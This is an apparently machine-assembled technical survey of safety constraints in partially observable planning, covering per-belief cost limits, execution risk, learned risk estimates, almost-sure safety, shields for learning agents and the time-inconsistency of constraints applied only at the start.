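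Suppose γ is 0.95, the allowance is 5, and the fallback costs 0.25 at every belief it reaches but would cost 1 at some other belief. Its expected total is 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5, so it is admissible. The test uses the higher cost and requires an allowance of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so the fallback fails. Searching deeper doesn't help, because the next allowance is (5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.95 = 5 again. At any depth ARCS can guarantee only five more steps, so the guaranteed horizon grows with depth but stays finite. A version with a time limit returns the best policy found so far and the number of steps it can guarantee.

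ARCS found admissible policies in all of Ho and colleagues' benchmarks, but it scales poorly. In the largest, a rock-collecting task with 247,809 states, five minutes of search produced only a policy that heads for the exit without collecting any rocks. One reason is that ARCS treats the same belief with two different allowances as two separate problems. On a version with 3,201 states and a limit too high to matter, it reached a reward of 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while a standard unconstrained planner reached 24.0. NASA JPL, which supported the research, has also adapted the formulation to rover missions, where the constraint is a minimum probability of completing a task, such as finishing the science before running out of power.

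### Limiting only the cost to come

Ho and colleagues' allowance depends on the cost already incurred, so an agent that incurs little early on may incur more later. Gan and Mandal instead give each state a threshold that doesn't depend on past cost. After every reachable history, the expected discounted cost from the current state onwards must stay within that threshold. This suits the robot in the crowd, because driving carefully earlier doesn't make it less dangerous now. But the threshold is also no stricter when the agent has already done a lot of harm.

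Leaving out past costs also makes random choices useful again. With a threshold of 3, a rover that has read "rocky" could enter tunnel A with probability 3/8. Once it has entered, the cost of 8 no longer counts because it is in the past. So Ho and colleagues' result about deterministic policies depends on counting past costs as well as on checking the limit at every history.

Gan and Mandal assume that the agent sees the state, but even then it needs to remember where it has been. In their example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. One starting state has a threshold of 0, and the other two states have thresholds of 1. An agent that considers only its current state can never take the reward, because it might have started in the state with threshold 0. If it remembers where it started, it can take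 the reward in the half of runs that begin in the other state.

They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy based only on the current state is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Policies that use the history are easier to find. Their algorithm calculates which combinations of reward and cost are achievable from each state, and the agent carries one combination as its target, updating it at each step. The algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the designer accepts small violations of the thresholds. However, it needs a finite set of states, and a POMDP usually has infinitely many beliefs.

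### Execution risk and RAO*

For a crash or a leak, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of failure. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, based such a limit on execution risk: the probability, given the current belief and policy, of at least one failure from now on. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the definition in a form that leads to this recursion:

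er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × (average of er over the next beliefs)

Here r(b) is the probability that the current state is already a failure. To get the next beliefs, the planner removes the failed states from b, rescales the rest, and then updates for the action and each possible observation. In the earlier tunnel with two stretches, suppose that hitting any rock counts as failure. After a "clear" report, the first stretch carries a risk of 0.2. Removing the failed states leaves only the case where the whole tunnel is clear, so the second stretch adds no risk and the execution risk is 0.2. Adding the two stretches' risks would give 0.4, because it counts the same rocks twice.

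RAO*, Santana and colleagues' search algorithm, uses this recursion to discard risky branches early. If the execution risk at a belief may be at most Δ, the average risk over the next beliefs may be at most (Δ − r) ÷ (1 − r). RAO* estimates the risk at each next belief with a number that is never higher than the true risk. If the average of these estimates exceeds the bound, the action can't be safe enough, and RAO* drops it without searching that branch further.

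For example, let Δ be 0.1 and the current risk 0.02, so the average estimated risk after an action may be at most 0.082. An action leads to one of two equally likely observations, with estimated risks of 0.01 and 0.20. Their average is 0.105, so RAO* discards the action. If the second estimate were 0.15, the average would be 0.08 and RAO* would keep the action, but it could still be unsafe. If the second branch carried another unavoidable 20% risk further on, the execution risk would be about 0.18, and only a deeper search would reveal this.

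Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions. RAO* finds optimal deterministic policies for a fixed number of steps, but it relies on good estimates of reward and risk. *Vulcan* (2018), Ayton and Williams's paper on a rival search method, notes that these are hard to construct for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO* has to recompute its policy each time the tree grows and ends up going through every possible policy.

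Execution risk also requires defining failure as a set of bad states, but a gambler's loss is a total over the whole run. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) covers such cases by limiting the probability that the total payoff falls below a set level.

### How safe, and in how many futures

A limit on execution risk belongs to the first view if it applies only at the initial belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe RAO* as applying the limit at every belief except the final ones, which brings it close to the second view. They object that RAO* still averages over the beliefs that follow. Suppose one step remains and three observations are equally likely, with the probability of being safe after each being 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, which meets a requirement of 0.7, although the agent is 90% likely to be unsafe after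 the first observation.

Their alternative uses two numbers, δ and ε. A sequence of future observations passes if every belief along it gives a probability of at least δ to being safe, and at least a share 1 − ε of the sequences must pass. The table compares the policy above with one that is safe with probability 0.7 after every observation. Both have an average risk of 30%.

| Required safety δ | Share allowed to fall short ε | Safe with probability 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | Safe with probability 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
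|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | fails | passes |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | passes | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | passes | fails |

The designer's choice of δ and ε can thus reverse which policy is acceptable. Only ε = 0 makes the limit hold at every belief. A positive ε removes the limit entirely in some futures, so the agent may continue even when its belief gives a 90% probability of being unsafe, as under the first view.

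Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticise execution risk because a fixed limit becomes harder to meet as the planning horizon grows. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.99 probability of being safe, the probability that the whole run is safe is only about 0.6. The run still satisfies their own constraint with δ = 0.99, which checks one belief at a time. Whether this is an advantage depends on the harm. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot will survive the mission needs the 0.6 figure. Checking beliefs separately can also miss a past failure, because a robot that may have gone through an obstacle counts as safe again once it is clear of the obstacle. Zhitnikov and Indelman acknowledge that execution risk has the advantage of not following a run beyond its first failure.

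The two-stage constraint is easier to compute than execution risk, however. Execution risk is calculated over only the safe states, while the reward is calculated over all states, so the two need different probabilities for future observations. The two-stage constraint uses the same beliefs as the reward. With ε = 0, the planner can delete an action as soon as one sampled observation leads to a belief below δ, and it never has to recheck the remaining actions. With ε = 0.05 and 100 sampled futures, it can accept a policy after 95 pass or reject it after six fail. These guarantees cover only the observations the planner has sampled. In simulations, the method was much faster than a planner based on execution risk and had about as many collisions.

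The safety test can use conditional value at risk instead of a probability. This limits how far inside an obstacle the robot would be in the worst cases, so it distinguishes a scrape from a serious crash. In their later work on tree search, Zhitnikov and Indelman also constrain the belief after the robot has moved but before it receives the next observation.

### A learned risk estimate with a moving limit

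A robot may not have time to search far enough ahead to calculate risk. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate this risk. The network takes a summary of the belief and predicts the future reward, a good action and the probability of failure. To train it, the planner runs many simulated episodes and labels each step by whether a failure happened then or later. The trained network then guides the tree search in the next round of episodes, which supply new training data.

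During the search, the planner chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is within a threshold, favoring those with high estimated reward. ConstrainedZero gives each belief its own threshold because a fixed one would sometimes exclude every action. Each threshold starts at the designer's target Δ₀. The planner raises the threshold by η(1 − Δ₀) when the latest risk estimate is above it and lowers it by ηΔ₀ otherwise, where η sets the step size. With a target of 1%, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. The planner also keeps the threshold high enough to allow at least one action and never applies one below the target.

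Moss and colleagues take this rule from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping prediction errors at a chosen rate. Without the added bounds, the threshold's increases and decreases would balance when 1% of the risk estimates lie above it, which is different from 1% of runs ending in failure. At a belief where every action is risky, the threshold rises above the target, so the designer's limit doesn't hold at every belief.

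The table shows results from 100 runs per task. In LightDark, the agent fails if it stops away from the goal. In the aircraft task, it fails if two aircraft are within 50 metres of each other in altitude at the end of an encounter. In carbon storage, any leak is a failure.

| Task | Target failure rate | Threshold | Failure rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | adaptive | 1% | 13.07 |
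| LightDark | 1% | fixed | 66% | 27.47 |
| Aircraft | 1% | adaptive | 0% | −0.74 |
| Aircraft | 1% | fixed | 3% | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | adaptive | 5% | 2.62 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | fixed | 69% | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, the fixed threshold led to far more failures, even though it looks stricter. Moss and colleagues think this is because it can't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. A more specific cause may be the scoring formula, which multiplies the score of any action over the threshold by zero. When every action is over the threshold, they all tie, and the search no longer distinguishes between a moderate risk and near-certain failure.

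On LightDark, ConstrainedZero also did better than a version of the planner that penalized failure, across penalties from 10 to 1,000. These results suggest that the method works on average, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% target, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Zhitnikov and Indelman add that the network learns from simulated data, so its error in the real world is unknown.

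### Two failures with one hidden cause

ConstrainedZero combines the risk p of failing now with the risk p′ of failing later as p + (1 − p)p′, sometimes with a discount on the later risk. Moss and colleagues derive this by assuming the two failures are independent. The recursion for execution risk has the same form, but it removes the failed states from the belief before calculating the later risk, whereas ConstrainedZero uses the ordinary belief.

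This matters when both failures depend on one hidden fact. In the tunnel whose two stretches are either both rocky or both clear, p and p′ are both 0.2 after a "clear" report. The formula gives 0.36, although the true risk is 0.2. The estimate isn't corrected if the rover learns about the rocks after the first stretch and before the second. If it finds rocks, p′ becomes 1 and the formula gives 1. If it finds none, p′ becomes 0 and the formula gives 0.2. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With a limit of 0.25, the planner would wrongly reject this tunnel.

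The formula can also understate the risk. Suppose a single boulder lies in one of the two stretches, with equal probability. A rover that drives through both is certain to hit it, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In general, the formula overstates the risk when getting through safely now makes a later failure less likely, and understates the risk when it makes a later failure more likely.

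The network learns from complete runs, so its estimates can reflect such links between later failures. The error arises when the search combines risks step by step inside the tree. Two of the three benchmarks hardly test for this error. In LightDark the agent can fail only when it stops, and in the aircraft task only at the end of the encounter, so there is no later failure to combine with the present one. Carbon storage is a better test because the same hidden rock formation affects the risk of a leak throughout. ConstrainedZero met its 5% target there, but the adaptive threshold may have compensated for errors in the risk estimates.

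## The third view: allow no violation on any run

A limit above zero permits some violations, and an agent that maximises reward will commit them wherever the reward is high enough. The third view is that, for some harms, no reward justifies any risk. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should avoid crashes even if this lowers its expected payoff. They also compare a policy whose payoff is either 100 or 0, with equal probability, with one whose payoff is always 20. The first policy has the higher average payoff, but if any payoff below 10 is a disaster, half of its runs end in disaster.

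With a limit of zero, the first two views also coincide, because safer histories can't offset risky ones. The drawback of the third view is that a one-in-a-billion chance of failure counts as much as an even chance. Few people live by such a rule, which would forbid every car journey, so the third view is most plausible for harms that the agent can rule out.

### What almost-sure safety requires

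The designer marks some states as failures, and a policy is almost surely safe if it enters them with probability 0. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability 1. Without this requirement, an agent could often stay safe by doing nothing.

If an agent avoids failure "almost surely", meaning with probability one, then it avoids failure on every run, according to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009). This is because a failure happens after a finite number of steps, and every finite sequence of steps that can happen has a probability above zero. Almost-sure guarantees normally allow exceptions that have probability zero. For example, an agent that must toss heads to reach a goal will almost surely reach it, but could in principle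 toss tails forever.

The exact probabilities in a belief don't matter, for the same reason. The probability of a route to failure is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each step, so it is zero only if one of those factors is zero. Lowering a factor from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the failure rarer but doesn't rule it out.

Which actions are permitted depends only on the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability. If the rover's sensor errors are independent, five "clear" reports in a row lower the probability of rocks to about one in a thousand, and ten lower it to about one in a million. But the support still contains both a rocky tunnel and a clear one, so the same actions are permitted as before the first report.

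The support is also easier to update than the belief. After action a and observation o, the new support contains every state s′ that the agent could have reached from some state s in the old support (T(s, a, s′) > 0) and in which it could have received o (Z(s′, a, o) > 0). A problem with n states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Junges and colleagues also show that if the agent can stay safe starting from one support, it can stay safe starting from any smaller support inside it. Free information can only remove states from the support, so under this view the agent never gains by refusing it.

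### A maze with two traps

Junges and colleagues illustrate their method with a small maze:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | wall | 7 | wall | 8 |
| 9 (trap) | wall | 10 (goal) | wall | 11 (trap) |

The robot has a map and can see which neighbouring cells are open, but it does not know which cell it is in. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same because each is open above and below. A robot that starts in one of them has the support {6, 7, 8}. If it moves up, it arrives in cell 1, 3 or 5. These cells look different from one another, so the support shrinks to a single cell.

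Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's construction treats each support as one state of a new problem, in which the agent always knows the state. Cells that look different can't share a support, so this maze has only 20 supports. The algorithm first deletes the six that contain a trap. It then deletes any support from which every action could lead to a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes. From {6, 7, 8}, moving down leads to {9, 10, 11}, which is already deleted, but moving up is safe, so {6, 7, 8} stays, as do the other 13 supports.

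The agent may now take an action only if every support that could result is one of the 14 remaining. At {6, 7, 8} it may not move down, even if it is 98% sure that it is in cell 7. If it moves up and sees openings to the left, to the right and below, it must be in cell 3. When it moves back down, its support is {7}, and it may continue to the goal. Cell 7 looks the same on both visits, but the agent has more options on the second because it remembers where it has been.

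Sometimes the algorithm has to forbid an action well before the failure. Suppose the shafts below the corridor are too steep to climb. Then the only move from cells 6, 7 and 8 is down, so the algorithm also deletes every support that contains 6 or 8. The agent may therefore no longer enter the shafts below cells 1 and 5, although the traps are still two moves away. An agent that starts with the support {6, 7, 8} has no safe policy.

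These rules keep the robot out of the traps but let it pace the corridor forever. Junges and colleagues therefore also exclude supports from which the agent can't be sure of eventually reaching the goal. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action then reaches the goal with probability 1, but it could take arbitrarily long.

### How hard the calculation is

Drawing on earlier results about games, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger state that deciding whether an almost surely safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can always settle the question, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the agent can see the state, the time grows only polynomially. When the state is hidden, it is harder still to decide whether the agent can keep the probability of failure below some positive limit over an unlimited time, because no algorithm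 can decide this in every case.

A safe policy can also need a lot of memory. In one of Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's examples, the agent lands in one of several loops and can't tell which. The loops' lengths are the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each loop has its own action, which is fatal at that loop's last position, and a reset action is fatal everywhere except at a last position. The agent has to count its steps and reset only when it would be at the last position whichever loop it is in. With ten loops the problem has just 131 states, but the last positions first coincide after 6,469,693,230 steps. Every step has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the start, so no real run would last that long, but a policy that can't count that far still isn't almost surely safe.

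Many practical problems are easier. Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports by using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. The solver searches for simple safe policies that depend only on the current observation. Each policy it finds becomes an action available in the next search, so later policies can be more complex. The method may miss some safe supports, but it never classifies an unsafe one as safe. It handled problems with billions of supports.

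*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) instead divides the problem into regions, calculates the safe actions for each region separately, and permits an action only if it is safe in every region's calculation. On a 16 × 16 grid with traps, this took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for the undivided problem. On a 20 × 20 grid it took 1,605 seconds, while the undivided calculation ran out of time.

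### Shields for learning agents

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent trained with penalties learns to avoid a trap only after falling in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues update the support after each observation and use the shield to remove any action that could lead out of the safe supports. The learning algorithm chooses from the remaining actions.

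The designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a transition that can happen. If the only aim is to avoid failure, the model may include transitions that never happen.

Carr, Junges and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks. In Obstacle, a robot that sometimes moves further than intended has to get past hidden traps. In Evade, a robot has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. The table shows how many of a standard learning algorithm's 5,000 training episodes included a violation, averaged over the six tasks. For the last two rows, the researchers began switching the shield off after 1,000 episodes.

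| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theory predicts the zeros when the shield's model fits the simulated world, so they don't show how well a shield would work with a wrong model. In the other rows, agents without a shield failed in 63% of training episodes and kept failing after training. Gradually switching off the shield preserved most of its benefit, but the third view doesn't allow even five violations.

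The shield also often made learning faster. In Obstacle, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. In Evade, the shield improved the trained agent only slightly, because it mostly blocked moves with a very small chance of a collision. Carr, Junges and colleagues accept that a shield could even lower performance in such a task.

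Shields can also be used outside reinforcement learning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) builds one into Monte Carlo tree search. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives shields to several agents that each see only part of the world. The better of its two designs prevented all collisions, and the agents still often reached their targets.

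### A guaranteed minimum on every run

Some harms, such as a gambler's losses, depend on the total over a run. For these, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues set a minimum payoff that every possible run must reach, then look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that guarantee this minimum.

In their example, a robot has to mine ore that is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise of type 2. Success pays 100, but the payoff halves with every step it takes. The robot can use a drill made for one type, which ends the mission with nothing if the ore is of the other type. It can use a safe drill that works on either type with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Or it can spend one step on a sensor that identifies the type with certainty. The best policy depends on the minimum:

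| Required minimum | Best policy | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | use the type 1 drill at once | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | try the safe drill up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| 12 | try the safe drill once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| 25 | use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

The planner tracks how much the robot still needs, much like the allowance in Ho and colleagues' method. Suppose the minimum is 12. If the safe drill fails on the first step, the sensor still guarantees 25 from the next step on, which is worth 12.5 now, so the robot may try the drill. After one failure, discounting raises the amount it needs to 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24. Another failure would again leave only 12.5, so the robot must now use the sensor, which guarantees 25. Its belief about the ore is the same at both steps, so a policy that depends only on the belief can't make both choices.

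The payoff the robot can guarantee depends only on the support. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues calculate it by assuming that an opponent picks the outcome of every action. A Monte Carlo tree search then chooses among the actions that still allow the robot to guarantee the required minimum, and the guarantee holds even if the search's belief estimates are inaccurate. In a task where a robot moves through a hallway with traps, raising the required minimum from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff by about 14%, from 7,137 to 6,161.

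The exact calculation assumes that the agent can observe its rewards. A rover that doesn't detect damage to its wheels doesn't meet this assumption. The planner can then still use a cautious lower bound on what the agent can guarantee, but this may forbid acceptable actions.

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* relaxes the requirement by letting the payoff fall short of the minimum with probability up to α. Its planner, RAMCP, starts with an upper bound of 1 on this risk. Each time a simulation finds a history that reaches the minimum, the planner stores the history and lowers the bound. A linear program then computes the best mixture of actions and how much risk to allow after each observation. If the search stops early, the true risk is still at most the larger of α and the bound found in the first search.

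On a hallway task with 67,584 states and α = 0.41, RAMCP's expected payoff was 1,166.8, compared with 645.0 when the planner could not randomise. Randomising helps, as under the first view, because α limits only the risk calculated at the start of a run. For the same reason, the agent may face a much higher risk after some observations.

### When no useful action is certainly safe

The main objection to the third view is that it often leaves an agent with noisy sensors nothing useful to do, just as it keeps the rover out of tunnel A. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) raises this objection against Carr, Junges and colleagues' shield. One of its examples is an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. If the network could mistake any state for any other, no image would remove a state from the support.

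A better sensor helps only if it can rule out failure. A sensor that is right 99.9% of the time but occasionally reports "clear" over rocks is no more use to the rover than one that is right 80% of the time. A sensor that never makes this mistake would be enough, even if it reported "rocky" on 70% of clear ground. But test data can't show that a mistake never happens. With the confidence intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use, 1,000 tests without a false "clear" are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of almost 0.4%. A zero probability of a false "clear" in the model therefore has to come from knowing how the sensor works, or from deciding to ignore very unlikely events.

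The designer can also define failure more coarsely. If rocks damage the rover's wheels but can't strand it, the designer can count only being stranded as failure and limit the expected cost of ordinary damage. A cap on the cost of each run works similarly. The rover may enter tunnel A under a cap of 10 but not under a cap of 9. Defining failure more coarsely is an option only if the worst possible outcome is tolerable.

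The remaining option is to permit a small risk. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that existing shields for POMDPs covered only almost-sure safety. Scarbro and Mangal's shield permits an action if the probability that it is safe meets a chosen threshold. The sensor's error rates are known only within intervals, so the shield tracks a range of beliefs and uses the least favourable one.

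In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states, and after an observation the probability of that state lies between 0.538 and 0.871. The shield permits the action at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. A shield based on the support would block it in either case. Because the threshold applies after every history, shielding with a threshold is a form of the second view. The method with a full guarantee is too slow for the largest models they tested, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also plans for the worst case within a range of probabilities, but for agents that see the state and must learn how their actions change it.

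Permitting a risk also makes shielding harder, even if the agent sees the state. When the permitted risk is zero, a shield can stop all unsafe behaviour without interfering with any safe policy, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They prove that for any permitted risk between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield that can do both.

For example, suppose an agent arrives at one of two forks with equal probability, each fork has a safe path and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy may then take the fatal path at one fork but not at both. On any run, the shield observes the agent's choice at only one fork, so it can't check what the agent would have done at the other. Heck and colleagues therefore divide the permitted risk between the forks in advance. This keeps the shield within the limit, but it also blocks some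 policies that would have met the limit.

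## Whether a rare discovery may license a known harm

When a constraint limits only the harm expected at the start, an agent may learn that an action will probably do harm and take it anyway, because the lesser harm it would have done had it learned something else keeps the average within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and consider it a fault in the standard constrained POMDP.

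### The rover counterexample

Ho and colleagues prove their point with a two-decision version of the cave problem. The rover can bypass the tunnels, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or drive up to them at no cost and take a sensor reading. The reading is equally likely to be "rocky" or "clear", and the rover then chooses between tunnel A and a lower-cost alternative. Tunnel A earns 12, with an expected cost of 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "clear". The cost limit is 5 and there is no discounting.

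The table compares three plans. The last row assumes that the alternative earns nothing and costs 5, which fits Ho and colleagues' benchmark results.

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected cost at the start | Expected cost after "rocky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up, then always take tunnel A | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Bypass the tunnels | 10 | 5 | no reading taken |
| Drive up, then take tunnel A only after "clear" | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |

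Always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so this policy meets the limit when evaluated at the start, and it earns the most reward. But on half of all runs, the rover receives a "rocky" report and still takes tunnel A at an expected cost of 8, although a route with a lower expected cost is available.

A constraint at every belief rules this plan out, and the best remaining plan is to bypass the tunnels. The bypass lowers the reward from 12 to 10, but the expected damage is 5 under both plans. Always taking tunnel A causes damage of 10 on half the runs and none on the rest, while the bypass causes damage of 5 on every run.

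A better solver would not change the rover's behaviour. An exact solver has to return the plan that always takes tunnel A, because no policy with an expected cost of at most 5 earns more than 12. A solver that avoids tunnel A after "rocky" has not found the best policy for the problem it was given. In the benchmarks, Kim and colleagues' approximate method never went over the limit on this task, but it earned only 8.39.

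Banning random choices doesn't help either, because always taking tunnel A is a deterministic policy. Under this policy, the rover still drives onto the probable rocks every time it reads "rocky".

The underlying problem is that the standard model can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, after the first step of an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal for the situation the agent has reached. When the limit applies to average cost, the rover's best choice after a "rocky" report also depends on the cost it would have incurred after a "clear" one.

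### Replanning can make things worse

In the counterexample, a rover that drives up, reads "rocky" and replans with the same limit of 5 will take the alternative. It therefore follows the third plan in the table and earns 6 on average, whereas bypassing the tunnels at the start would have earned 10.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes two kinds of agent that avoid this trap. A "pre-committer" picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, which earns the rover 12. A "sophisticated" agent anticipates its own later choices, so it bypasses the tunnels and earns 10. The paper's main objection to pre-commitment is that the agent may have to follow an outdated plan when events differ from what it expected, especially over a long horizon.

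Replanning can even produce a result that is worse in every case, as Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, show with a traveller. The traveller can drive to junction B or junction B′, each 10 minutes away, and finds out there whether traffic is normal (probability 0.8) or busy. The remaining times in minutes are:

| Route | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
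|---|---|---|
| From B to the destination | 50 | 110 |
| From B′ straight to the destination | 60 | 70 with probability 0.8, otherwise 150 |
| From B′ to the destination through B | 55 | 115 |

The traveller wants the shortest average journey time with a variance of at most 360. The best plan is to drive to B′, go through B if traffic is normal, and go straight on if it is busy. This takes 71.2 minutes on average, with a variance of 358.5.

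But if the traveller reaches B′, finds busy traffic and applies the limit again, the straight road is no longer acceptable, because its variance is now above 1,000. The traveller instead chooses the route through B, which takes exactly 115 minutes. The traveller therefore goes through both junctions whatever the traffic, which always takes 5 minutes longer than driving to B from the start. The variance of the whole journey is then 576, so reapplying the limit also makes the journey exceed the original limit.

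Osogami and Morimura prove that this conflict can't arise under an ordinary expected-reward objective if every plan that meets the constraint now will also meet it later. A cap on the worst possible outcome has this property, and so does Ho and colleagues' constraint.

### An older dispute about consistency

Haviv described a similar conflict in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), for agents that see the state. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example. An agent has a 50% chance of entering a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between earning $10 and $20 per step, and the $20 option puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5%.

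The $20 option would bring the average to 15%, so the agent has to take $10, even though the $20 option would meet the limit by itself once the agent has avoided the unlucky part. Unlike the rover, which is allowed to do more harm because of good news it didn't get, Haviv's agent has to give up income because of bad luck it avoided.

Chong and colleagues reply that the original plan is still optimal at the later state if the limit there is adjusted for what happens in the other cases. The unlucky half of the runs uses more than its share of the 12.5%, which leaves the other half a limit of 5%. The same arithmetic applies to the rover. Runs with a "clear" report cost 2, which is 3 below the limit, so the limit after "rocky" rises to 8, exactly the expected cost of tunnel A. The rover's plan is therefore consistent if the limit is adjusted in this way.

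The trouble is how far the limit can move. If a discovery has probability p and the expected cost in all other cases is c, then a limit of ĉ at the start permits this expected cost after the discovery:

ĉ + (ĉ − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p

For the rover, this is 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. The agent may knowingly do more harm after a discovery if that discovery is rarer. If the alarming report came up in only one run out of 100, and the other runs still cost 2, the permitted cost would be 5 + 3 × 99 = 302.

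Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, and will be broke 20% of the time after losing the lottery and living carefully. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. No behaviour could break this limit, so the winner may squander everything. The winner gets this freedom because winning was unlikely, regardless of the size of the prize.

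Misjudging a small probability can also make a policy break its limit. If the rover's one-in-100 discovery actually happens in two of every 100 runs, and the rover accepts a cost of 302 each time, the average cost is 0.02 × 302 + 0.98 × 2 = 8, which exceeds even the original limit of 5. Designers often have little data on rare events, so errors of this size are easy to make.

Chong and colleagues accept that the form of the constraint is a legitimate concern. They cite the idea, from work on risk-averse planning, that a decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Chow and Pavone similarly complain that researchers have paid limited attention to consistency over time in most constrained control methods, and design risk constraints that have it.

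Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every run, with probability one. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. But it rules out every policy in Haviv's example, because half the runs enter the part where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues instead suggest limiting only the consequences of the agent's decisions. The limit would then not apply to the unlucky part, which the agent can't avoid, and the agent could take the $20 option.

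Ho and colleagues' constraint has no such exemption. If the rover had even a small, unavoidable chance of finding that every option cost at least 8, no policy would be admissible under a limit of 5. A constraint applied only at the start could still be met, because it averages this outcome with others. A designer who wants a limit at every belief may therefore need a separate rule for harm the agent can't prevent.

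### How often the two standards disagree

Ho and colleagues tested how often self-destruction occurs in four kinds of task. One was the counterexample, with a sensor that is right 85% of the time. The others were the tiger task, where listening for the tiger costs 1 each time; RockSample, where a rover collects rocks of unknown quality; and Tunnels, where it chooses among three tunnels.

The researchers compared ARCS, their planner for problems with a limit at every belief, with CGCP, a near-optimal planner for the standard constrained POMDP. Each planner had 300 seconds to prepare a policy, which they then simulated 1,000 times. They also tested a version of CGCP that replanned at every step, with 300 seconds for each decision, but simulated it only 100 times. The "over" columns show the share of runs in which the belief costs already charged exceeded the limit. ARCS had no such runs.

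| Task | Limit | CGCP reward | CGCP over | Replanning CGCP reward | Replanning CGCP over | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 5 | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 1 | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 1 | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 1 | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
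| Tunnels | 1 | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

Ho and colleagues call each run that exceeds the limit a violation, but CGCP is designed only to keep the average cost within the limit. It did so on every task, allowing for sampling error. On the counterexample, for instance, its average cost was 5.19, with a standard error of 0.16. The percentages therefore show how often the two standards disagree, not how often CGCP fails.

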